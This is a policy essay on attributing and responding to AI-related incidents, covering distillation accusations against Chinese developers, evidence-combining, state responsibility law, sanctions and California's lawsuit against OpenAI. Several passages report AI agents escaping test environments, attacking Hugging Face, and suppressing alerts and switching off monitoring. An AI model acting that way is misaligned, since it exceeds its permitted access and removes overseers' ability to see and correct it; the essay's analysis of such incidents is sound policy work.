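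Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, since a group that learns which clue exposed it will stop leaving that clue. But outside security researchers complained that they had nothing to check. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. This may just be looser wording, but an ally that relied on the original accusation should ask whether the company has become less sure.

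The same September report makes a better case against a Russian group that attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic said one operator spoke Russian, gave the operator's online name and listed the group's malware. Anthropic also said its attribution was "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July. An allied agency could compare these details with its own records without asking Anthropic for anything.

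### The distillation accusations of 2026

Anthropic published more of its reasoning when it accused Chinese developers of copying its models. On 23 February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in each attribution. It had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through data attached to their requests, and had matched similar data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

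This is fairly good evidence of who operated the accounts, but outsiders saw only Anthropic's description of the records. Anthropic also competes with the three developers and argued that the findings strengthened the case for the chip export controls it already supported. An ally would be wise to ask for a sample of the records before repeating the accusation.

The US government repeated the accusation anyway and widened it. In April a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported. In June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI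 model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July to Alibaba, according to WDEZ.

On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named those four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They listed the American models each company had allegedly copied from. They also called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

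The claim about strategy is harder to support than the claim about accounts. American logs show what Chinese companies took, but measuring how much it helped them would require the companies' own training records. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, or roughly 1%, though it may have taken far more from other developers. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticised Moonshot's Kimi K3 model on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. OpenAI's president was similarly cautious in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. But on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Even if the accusation is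 true, Moonshot's own engineers could still be responsible for most of K3's ability.

The agencies also appear to have made a mistake with their dates. They wrote that DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of that September. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, which might explain part of the confusion. The discrepancy doesn't show that the main accusation is false, but allied experts would have caught this sort of error if they had reviewed the draft.

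Moonshot had already denied the charge against K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, credited K3's performance to original engineering and said it did not replicate existing models, 李 reported. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, the time between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. Xian left out that Fable had also been on sale for three days in June. The timing is good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but weaker evidence against the agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data, because a developer can add such data late in training.

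Chinese officials mostly disputed that the conduct was wrong. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry had not addressed the claims about individual companies. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company gains little from arguing publicly with a foreign intelligence agency.

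The case against the Chinese state is the weakest part of the attribution. American intelligence agencies said only that the government "likely" knew, a word they normally use for a probability of 55 to 80%, and did not accuse it of directing anyone.

### Combining reports without counting the same evidence twice

An ally will often have several reports about the same suspect, and has to decide how sure they make it when taken together. Probability theory gives a rule for this. The investigator converts the starting probability into odds, then multiplies by how many times likelier each finding would be if the suspect were guilty than if the suspect were innocent:

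final odds = starting odds × strength of finding A × strength of finding B

Suppose investigators begin with a 20% probability that a certain group carried out an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. A developer's payment records point to the group, and so does a message that an intelligence agency intercepted. Each finding is five times more likely if the group is guilty than if it is innocent. If the findings are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 5 × 5 = 6.25 to 1, a probability of 86%.

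Now suppose the agency had only read a summary of the developer's records and repeated its conclusion. The agency's report would add no evidence, so the odds would be 1/4 × 5 = 1.25 and the probability 56%. A government that mistook the two reports for independent ones would feel ready to make an accusation that was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If the agency also had some evidence of its own that doubled the odds, the probability would be 71%.

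Western governments made this mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed on what he said but did not let American officers question him until after the invasion. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports from this one man. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that several sources had described the laboratories. American intelligence had already labelled one of the others a fabricator, but the people preparing the speech missed the warning.

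Britain had also received Curveball's claims from the Germans, so its agreement with the United States was much weaker evidence than it seemed. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found none of the laboratories he had described, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. Germany reasonably wanted to protect its source, but this prevented the Americans from discovering that he was unreliable.

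Allies share secrets quickly by using tear-lines, which leave out the details of where a report came from. This makes it easier to mistake one source for two. An official in The Hague who receives one tear-line from Britain and another from the United States cannot tell whether both rest on a single intercept. Agencies could reduce this problem by giving each source a random code that stays the same in every report that uses it. The Dutch official would see the same code twice and know to count the evidence once. But a reader could learn a little about a source by collecting everything marked with its code, so agencies might prefer to let a few cleared officials compare the sources instead.

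OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in April 2026 to share information about suspected Chinese copying, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Sharing helps them find campaigns that use several providers. But if one company mistakenly puts an innocent reseller's address on the shared list, the others may find the address in their logs and appear to confirm the mistake. An ally should therefore ask each company what it had found before it saw the list. It should also be careful about treating each agency's signature on an advisory as separate confirmation. The three agencies behind the 8 September advisory may all have relied on the same company records.

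### Accusing a state together

Governments make joint accusations partly because a suspect can dismiss one rival more easily than a group of countries. The Microsoft Exchange case of 2021 is probably the best-known example. Early that year, hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, which many organisations use to run their email, to break into tens of thousands of servers worldwide. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March and blamed a group called Hafnium, which it described as state-sponsored and based in China. The United States and its allies published their own conclusions on 19 July, four and a half months later.

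| Government or organisation | What it said about the Exchange attack |
| --- | --- |
| United States | "High degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible |
| United Kingdom | "Almost certain" that a Chinese state-backed group began and exploited it |
| Canada and Australia | The Ministry of State Security was responsible |
| New Zealand | Chinese state-sponsored hackers had exploited the flaws in New Zealand |
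| Japan | Supported the American and British statements |
| European Union | The activity came from Chinese territory, and China should not allow this |
| NATO | Acknowledged the statements of individual members |

The European Union did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering anything, and NATO made no finding of its own. More governments could take part because each could limit its statement to what its own evidence and politics supported. But these differences also made it easy for China to reply that its accusers disagreed. Even the two firmest statements, from Britain and the United States, were hard to compare, because British agencies use "almost certain" for a probability of at least 95%, while the American phrase describes how good the evidence is.

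Little of the evidence that governments released that day linked the Exchange attack to the ministry. American agencies published a guide to more than 50 techniques that Chinese state hackers used. The Justice Department also unsealed charges against four Chinese citizens, three of them described as state security officers, but those charges concerned a campaign that had ended in 2018. China called the accusations groundless. A fuller account came only in July 2025, when American prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese men over the Exchange intrusions. Italian police had arrested one of them in Milan. Prosecutors alleged that the men had worked on the orders of the ministry's Shanghai bureau.

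The public accusation was useful even without that evidence, because other victims learned from it whom to look for. Governments needed more evidence to punish anyone, and what they could do with an attribution also depended on the law.

No ally signed the September 2026 distillation advisory, although it called for sharing information with "allied nations". Allied governments may have lacked access to the logs or seen the matter as a commercial dispute. If Washington wants allies to sign next time, it will probably have to show them the evidence some weeks before publication and let each choose its own wording.

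### When international law treats an act as a state's own

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept the central ones as law. Three of the rules matter most in AI cases.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for what its organs do, including its army, police and intelligence services. If a Chinese intelligence officer had used Claude to break into a foreign ministry, this article would apply whether the officer or the AI model chose the method. A related rule makes a state responsible even when its officials exceed their orders. The same reasoning probably applies when an agency's AI agent goes beyond its instructions, since the agency chose to use it, though no international court has decided such a case.

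Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test applies to hired hackers, like those in the Exchange indictment, and it is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua were not American acts, even though the United States had financed, trained and armed the rebels, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test for organised armed groups, but the court reaffirmed its own test in 2007. Evidence that a ministry gives a hacking company money and computers would therefore not be enough. Investigators would usually need evidence of an order for the particular operation, which only a human source or an intercepted message is likely to supply.

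Article 11 applies when a state later adopts somebody else's act as its own. The militants who seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 did not at first act for the state. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the court held that the occupation had become an act of Iran. Praise alone is not enough to make an act the state's own. The Chinese commerce ministry defended distillation in general but called the American accusations groundless, so it did not adopt anything the six companies had allegedly done.

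Under these rules, the companies' conduct would not be an act of China merely because it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A state that knowingly lets people on its territory harm another country may still be responsible for its own failure to stop them. The court established that principle in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Governments disagree about whether it is binding for computer attacks. The EU's wording in 2021 drew on a similar but voluntary UN norm.

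Attribution alone does not establish legal responsibility, because the act must also break an international obligation. The American agencies said that the six companies had violated terms of use, which are private contracts. Shen reported that researchers defending Moonshot argued that copyright does not protect a model's output. International law has no general ban on spying, although a particular operation may breach another country's sovereignty. Allies could therefore agree on who carried out the 2025 espionage campaign and still disagree on whether it was unlawful.

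### Proposals for an independent body

An accused state can always reply that its accusers are rivals with secret evidence, so several groups have proposed an independent body to investigate serious cyberattacks. In 2016 and 2017, Microsoft suggested a body of experts from governments, companies and universities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, proposed one in 2017 without government members, so that the public would find its conclusions easier to trust.

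The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons shows what such a body can achieve. Its members voted in 2018 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but the investigation gave other countries a detailed public account that did not depend on American or British intelligence.

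A body that investigates AI incidents would have a harder job than one that works from physical samples. Several laboratories can test the same soil sample, but one company may hold the only copy of a log and could edit it before anyone else looked. Chinese developers would be unlikely to open their training records. Intelligence agencies would share little with a body that planned to publish its evidence, and without their help the body could seldom show that a state gave an order. Companies would also have to let the body in, so it would miss incidents they preferred to keep quiet. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR in and had the security company CrowdStrike check OpenAI's main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

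Some in Congress want the US government, rather than an outside body, to establish who was responsible. A bill that a House committee approved in April 2026 would require the government to assess attempts to copy American models and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government could compare the companies' evidence with secret intelligence, which an outside body could not do. But foreign governments would have little reason to see an American list of Chinese competitors as neutral, especially if it led directly to sanctions.

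A smaller body with a narrower task looks more practical. A standing panel of technical experts from several allied countries could examine which model acted, whose accounts it used and who built it, and leave governments to decide whether a state was involved. Companies could agree in advance to show the panel their records in confidence after a serious incident. They could also send it a hash of the relevant logs on the first day, so the panel could detect later changes. The panel would publish its confidence in each answer and say which findings came from independent records. It could also clear people and companies, such as the Norwegian firm whose stolen key paid for the attack on the Dutch power company.

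## Consequences for states and companies

Once allies agree on which state or company was responsible, they still need to identify a rule it broke. The rule can come from a law, a treaty, a public commitment or a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Some rules of each kind exist for frontier AI, but they are firmer for companies than for the states that host them.

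### Standards of responsible conduct

Companies answer first to national law. The EU, California and New York have rules written for frontier developers, and older laws on negligence, consumer protection and computer crime also apply. Computer-crime laws are hard to apply to AI accidents because they usually require a person who intended to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face.

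No treaty sets safety rules for frontier models. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. General international law still limits what states may do with AI, for example by prohibiting them from using AI agents to tamper with another country's election. But Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that international law does not bind companies. An ally that wants to penalise a developer therefore has to use some country's domestic law.

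Public commitments fill part of the gap. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and not to develop or release a model that exceeded them. The White House Accord of September 2026 added promises about monitoring and audits. Neither has its own penalty, but a company that advertises its safeguards and then neglects them may be deceiving its customers, which is punishable under consumer law. California is now testing that argument against OpenAI.

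States have a duty of care too, which lawyers call due diligence, though governments disagree about its scope. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged land in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled in a case about mines in Albanian waters. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the 1949 ruling: the state must know about the harm coming from its territory, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it.

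In 2021 a group of UN governmental experts said that a state knows about a computer attack if it is aware of the activity or if someone has notified it in good faith. The state should then take feasible steps to stop the activity, but it need not monitor every network in the country. A confidential warning therefore has a legal use, because once an ally sends evidence to the country hosting an attacker, that country loses its best excuse, which is that it didn't know. The evidence has to be detailed enough to act on, and a tear-line (the part of an intelligence report cleared for wider sharing) probably isn't if it identifies no server.

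Governments still disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. Most NATO allies think it is, but Britain and the United States do not, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 paper from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The CCDCOE's reference page *Due diligence* lists Canada and New Zealand among the countries that call the duty voluntary and Australia among those that call it binding. Australia is therefore the only Five Eyes member that considers it binding. The International Law Commission took up the question in 2025, and its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged in a first report in April 2026 that the duty's legal character was unclear.

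State responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, so a state may argue that it isn't responsible when an AI agent does something nobody expected. That argument has been weaker since July 2026, because a government that has read about hundreds of agents escaping a test can foresee another escape, even if it can't foresee what the agents will attack.

### What allies can do to a state

| Response | What allies need first | Example |
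| --- | --- | --- |
| Private protest | Enough confidence to risk an awkward meeting | An ambassador asks a government to shut down a server that is attacking hospitals |
| Public naming | A conclusion they can defend when the accused state denies it | The joint statements on the Microsoft Exchange attack |
| Retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act) | No breach of international law by the target | Expelling diplomats; ending joint AI research |
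| Sanctions and export controls | Authority under each ally's own law | Freezing a hacker's assets; refusing to sell chips to a laboratory |
| Countermeasures (acts that would normally be unlawful) | A breach of international law by a state, and several other conditions | Suspending a treaty payment; disabling the attacking server remotely |

A private protest protects sources best and lets the other government stop without losing face, but it is easy to ignore. In September 2016 President Obama privately told Vladimir Putin to stop interfering in the American election, and more stolen emails appeared the following month.

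Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful action, needs no proof that the target broke international law, so it suits cases such as distillation, where the alleged wrong is breaching a company's terms of use. Many sanctions count as retorsion. *The Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) notes that broad categories of economic measures are probably consistent with international law. Other sanctions may breach a trade or investment treaty, and a government that uses them has to rely on the treaty's security exception or justify them as countermeasures.

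The United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, so it cannot threaten to impose those controls as a punishment. A restriction that stays in place whatever the target does also gives the target no reason to change. Allies that want to influence behaviour would need to keep some measures in reserve, and to lift any they impose when the behaviour stops.

### The Salisbury expulsions

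One of the largest joint uses of retorsion followed an attempted murder in the English city of Salisbury. In March 2018, Russian military intelligence officers used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison.

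Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats ten days after the attack. On 26 March the United States and more than a dozen EU countries announced expulsions. In all, 28 other countries and NATO expelled more than 150 Russian officials, including 60 expelled by the United States.

Britain had persuaded its allies by showing them unusually sensitive intelligence in private. In April it published a short summary saying that Russia had tested ways of applying nerve agents to door handles. Allies could act quickly because the treaty on diplomatic relations lets a country expel a diplomat at any time without giving a reason or proving anything in court. Each ally chose how many people to expel. Austria expelled nobody, and New Zealand said it could find no undeclared Russian spies. A British public inquiry, which worked to a more demanding standard, published its findings on Russia's responsibility in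 December 2025, more than seven years after the expulsions.

The expulsions hurt Russian intelligence but did not stop it. Russia expelled a similar number of Western diplomats. On 13 April Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was analysing the Salisbury poison. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in Russia, also with Novichok.

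### Whether naming and sanctions work in cyberspace

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chinese commercial espionage. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In September 2015, while the US government was openly considering sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from dozens a month to fewer than ten.

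The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the charges may have contributed. But China was also reorganising its armed forces and fighting corruption within them, and the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Sanctions have not stopped some other attackers. The United States sanctioned the Russian criminal group Evil Corp in 2019, which made it risky for victims to pay ransoms. Members of the group carried on with different malicious software, apparently to hide who they were. North Korea was already under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world when its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Sanctions may even encourage such thefts by leaving the country with few other sources of foreign money.

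Threats seem to work best on a state that still has something to lose and can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour, as China could in 2015. Even then, the effect may last only a few years. The effect is also hard to measure, because outsiders never see the attacks that a government decides not to launch.

### Countermeasures and who may take them

If a foreign intelligence service used AI agents to attack an ally's hospitals, the ally could expel diplomats without much legal difficulty. But if it broke into the service's computers to disable the agents, it would probably need to justify this as a countermeasure. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) sets out the conditions for countermeasures, which come mainly from the International Law Commission's articles.

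An ally may take countermeasures only if the attack was the act of a state and breached international law. This test is objective, so an ally that targets the wrong country breaks the law even if it sincerely believed that country was responsible, although its good faith might reduce its responsibility. In the earlier example, two independent reports raised the probability of guilt to 86%. An ally that took countermeasures on that evidence would have roughly a one in seven chance of targeting an innocent state.

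The injured state's response must aim to make the other state stop or repair the damage, not to punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state should normally first call on the other to stop, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it can act without notice when it urgently needs to protect its rights. Some governments consider even these steps unsuited to cyberspace, where a warning gives the attacker time to move. Dias thinks the existing rules are flexible enough to allow quick and covert responses.

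The response need not resemble the attack, so the ally could freeze payments it owes the other state. It could also delete stolen model weights from a foreign ministry's servers, but the legal basis would be doubtful because spying alone may not breach international law. The thief would probably also have another copy.

Governments have disagreed since 2019 about whether a country may take countermeasures in support of another that has suffered a cyberattack. In May of that year, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured may do so. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, reads this as a call to change the law, and notes that by 2021 Estonia was describing such measures as already permitted. France rejected the idea in September 2019 and repeated its view in 2021. Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet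 see enough state practice, or enough governments accepting the idea as law, but it accepted that an injured state may ask others for help.

The argument for letting countries take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally is mainly about fairness. A powerful country can respond to a computer attack itself, but a small one may have all its experts busy restoring hospital systems. Supporters also point out that countries are allowed to defend one another against an armed attack. The main argument against is that strong countries could use a weak ally's injury as a pretext. In its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the countries Nicaragua had wronged could take countermeasures against it, not the United States. That case involved American military force that the victims had not asked for, so the court might decide differently about a peaceful response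 that the victim had invited.

Only 11 of the 33 states that had published positions on cyber law by June 2025 addressed the subject, and Delerue counts six that clearly support some form of it. Some of the six accept it only for breaches of obligations owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on aggression, so an attack on one country's power grid may not qualify.

In most AI emergencies, this dispute matters less than its prominence suggests. Any state may use retorsion, and an AI attack that reaches six states may give each of them its own right to respond. An uninjured ally may also assist an injured state, if the help is itself lawful. For example, Estonia could give the injured state the address of the attacking server and lend it engineers, and the injured state would decide whether to act. The dispute matters most when only one state is attacked and it lacks the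 skill to respond even with help. According to Delerue, no state has yet publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, so nobody knows how strictly other governments would apply the conditions.

### Fines, lawsuits and lost business

Companies are easier to punish than states because they have customers, suppliers and bank accounts in many countries. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently breaching their duties under the AI Act, withholding documents, refusing testers access to a model or ignoring a demand to reduce a risk. It can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

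A fine deters a company only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion saves €200 million by testing its agents without proper monitoring. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.2 billion, which outweighs the saving if the chance of detection is above one in six. California's $1 million maximum for a breach of SB 53 would not outweigh the saving even if detection were certain. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so for the EU's fine to deter the developer, the chance of detection would usually have to be higher than one in six.

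A market ban is harsher, but it also hurts customers, as European companies found when Fable 5 became unavailable in June. A ban does little against a developer that has already released its model's weights.

Victims can also sue. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to hand over court-ordered evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a hospital would need another legal route. The rules also apply only to products that a company has put on the market, so they don't cover agents that escape from an internal test. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points to the wider problem that liability law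 generally stops at a border, even though AI can do damage anywhere.

Losing a supplier can harm a company more than losing a lawsuit. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE, which had broken an agreement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE stopped its main operations. Losing cloud services can disrupt a company just as quickly. After the EU sanctioned the Indian refinery company Nayara Energy in July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services for several days, although Microsoft is American and India had not joined the sanctions.

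A frontier developer depends even more heavily on chips and data centres, so cutting off its suppliers is probably the strongest penalty available. But the penalty is open to political bargaining. President Trump intervened for ZTE during trade talks with China, and the company regained access to its suppliers in July 2018 after agreeing to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

### California's case against OpenAI

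The most important pending case began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares.

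Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's discovery, reported by the company in October, that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

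*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, but allied governments have no list to check this against. Bonta's office says it could not get the details either and that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

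The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The total penalties depend on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted only 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000. If it counted every misleading message to a customer, they could owe far more. California courts counted individual communications in this way when they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $300 million over its marketing of surgical mesh.

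OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation it had commissioned and its stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Other developers' models have taken unauthorised actions in tests, but that would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own precautions.

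The case is at its earliest stage, and the allegations are unproven and sometimes simplified. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report shows that an internal alert led it to start stopping the tests a day before the companies compared evidence. The nuisance claim is the harder one to predict. California courts accepted a similar claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular companies and agencies rather than the public as a whole.

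Other states besides California have also taken an interest. Florida sued OpenAI in June on other grounds, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states pressing the company over the July breach. If a court ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents properly, people in other countries would benefit as much as Californians.

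### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows that this power can be used for other purposes. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a risk under two laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The restrictions covered the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work.

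In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation of Anthropic unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the court considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

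On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary had skipped a notice required by Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

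The Pentagon's concern has some substance, because a developer could change a model or restrict its use during a war in which an army depends on it. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from another company. With the designation, the Pentagon also told contractors that Anthropic was dangerous, after an argument in which the company had openly said what it would not allow. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were testing Anthropic's models and signing a safety agreement with it.

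If Washington asked allies to exclude a developer on security grounds, they would have to work out whether the developer had done something dangerous or had merely angered an official. Washington could make such requests more credible by showing allies the evidence, hearing the company's answer before making them, and letting a court review the decision. An ally should be reluctant to join a ban with none of these safeguards.

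### Why secret intelligence rarely reaches a court

International law does not require governments to reveal their evidence when they accuse another state, as the CCDCOE paper noted. Courts are stricter, because a defendant normally has the right to see the evidence and challenge it. An intelligence report may rest on an informant whom the government cannot safely bring to court, or on an intercepted message that would reveal how the agency obtained it. If the report came from an ally, originator control means the government also needs that ally's permission to disclose it.

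A 1980 law lets judges in American criminal trials replace secret documents with summaries if the defendant can still mount a fair defence. If a judge decides that the defence needs the original, the government may have to drop the charge to keep the document secret. Britain generally bars prosecutors from using communications it has intercepted itself as evidence in criminal trials. Its courts can hear secret evidence in some civil cases, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the person who cannot see it.

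A British case shows why allies worry that courts will disclose the intelligence they share. Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, said British officials had known he was being mistreated in American custody. In 2010 a British court ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs based on American intelligence, after the United States had warned that publication could affect intelligence sharing. Parliament created the present procedure for civil cases in 2013, partly to reassure allies.

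Sanctions can also fail when a government cannot show a court its evidence. In 2013 the EU's highest court confirmed the annulment of a freeze on the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because the authorities had not backed up their allegations of links to terrorism. If the EU sanctioned a Chinese developer based on an American tear-line (a version of an intelligence report with sources and methods removed), the developer could bring a similar challenge, and the EU might have no evidence it could show the judges.

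Investigators often avoid presenting secret intelligence in court by using it only as a lead. If an informant says that a gang used a certain AI account, police can get a court order for the provider's records and present those instead. A defendant may fairly object if prosecutors hide how the investigation began. This method suits AI cases better than most espionage cases, because a developer's logs are ordinary business records. Officials should therefore keep these logs separate from any secret report that uses them.

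### Evidence that regulators can exchange

Financial regulators have shared evidence across borders for decades. More than 120 securities regulators have signed a 2002 agreement that commits them to obtaining bank records, trading records and statements for one another. The requesting regulator states what it is investigating and why it needs the material. The other regulator collects the material under its own legal powers, so a court in the requesting country can usually accept it. The agreement allows the material to be used in enforcement proceedings and restricts its disclosure for other purposes.

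The arrangement works partly because regulators must show, before signing, that their national law lets them help. The testing agreements between AI security institutes have no such condition, and the institutes generally cannot force a company to hand over documents.

Competition regulators have found it harder to share companies' secrets. Under many of their agreements, they can discuss a case but cannot exchange confidential documents unless the company consents. Companies often consent in merger cases because they want the reviews to finish quickly. A few agreements allow some confidential exchanges without consent, including one between the United States and Australia from 1999 and one between the EU and Switzerland from 2013.

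Competition law also offers a way to encourage early reports. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can usually escape the fine. An AI regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer that both reports an incident before anyone else discovers it and lets the regulator share the report with named allies.

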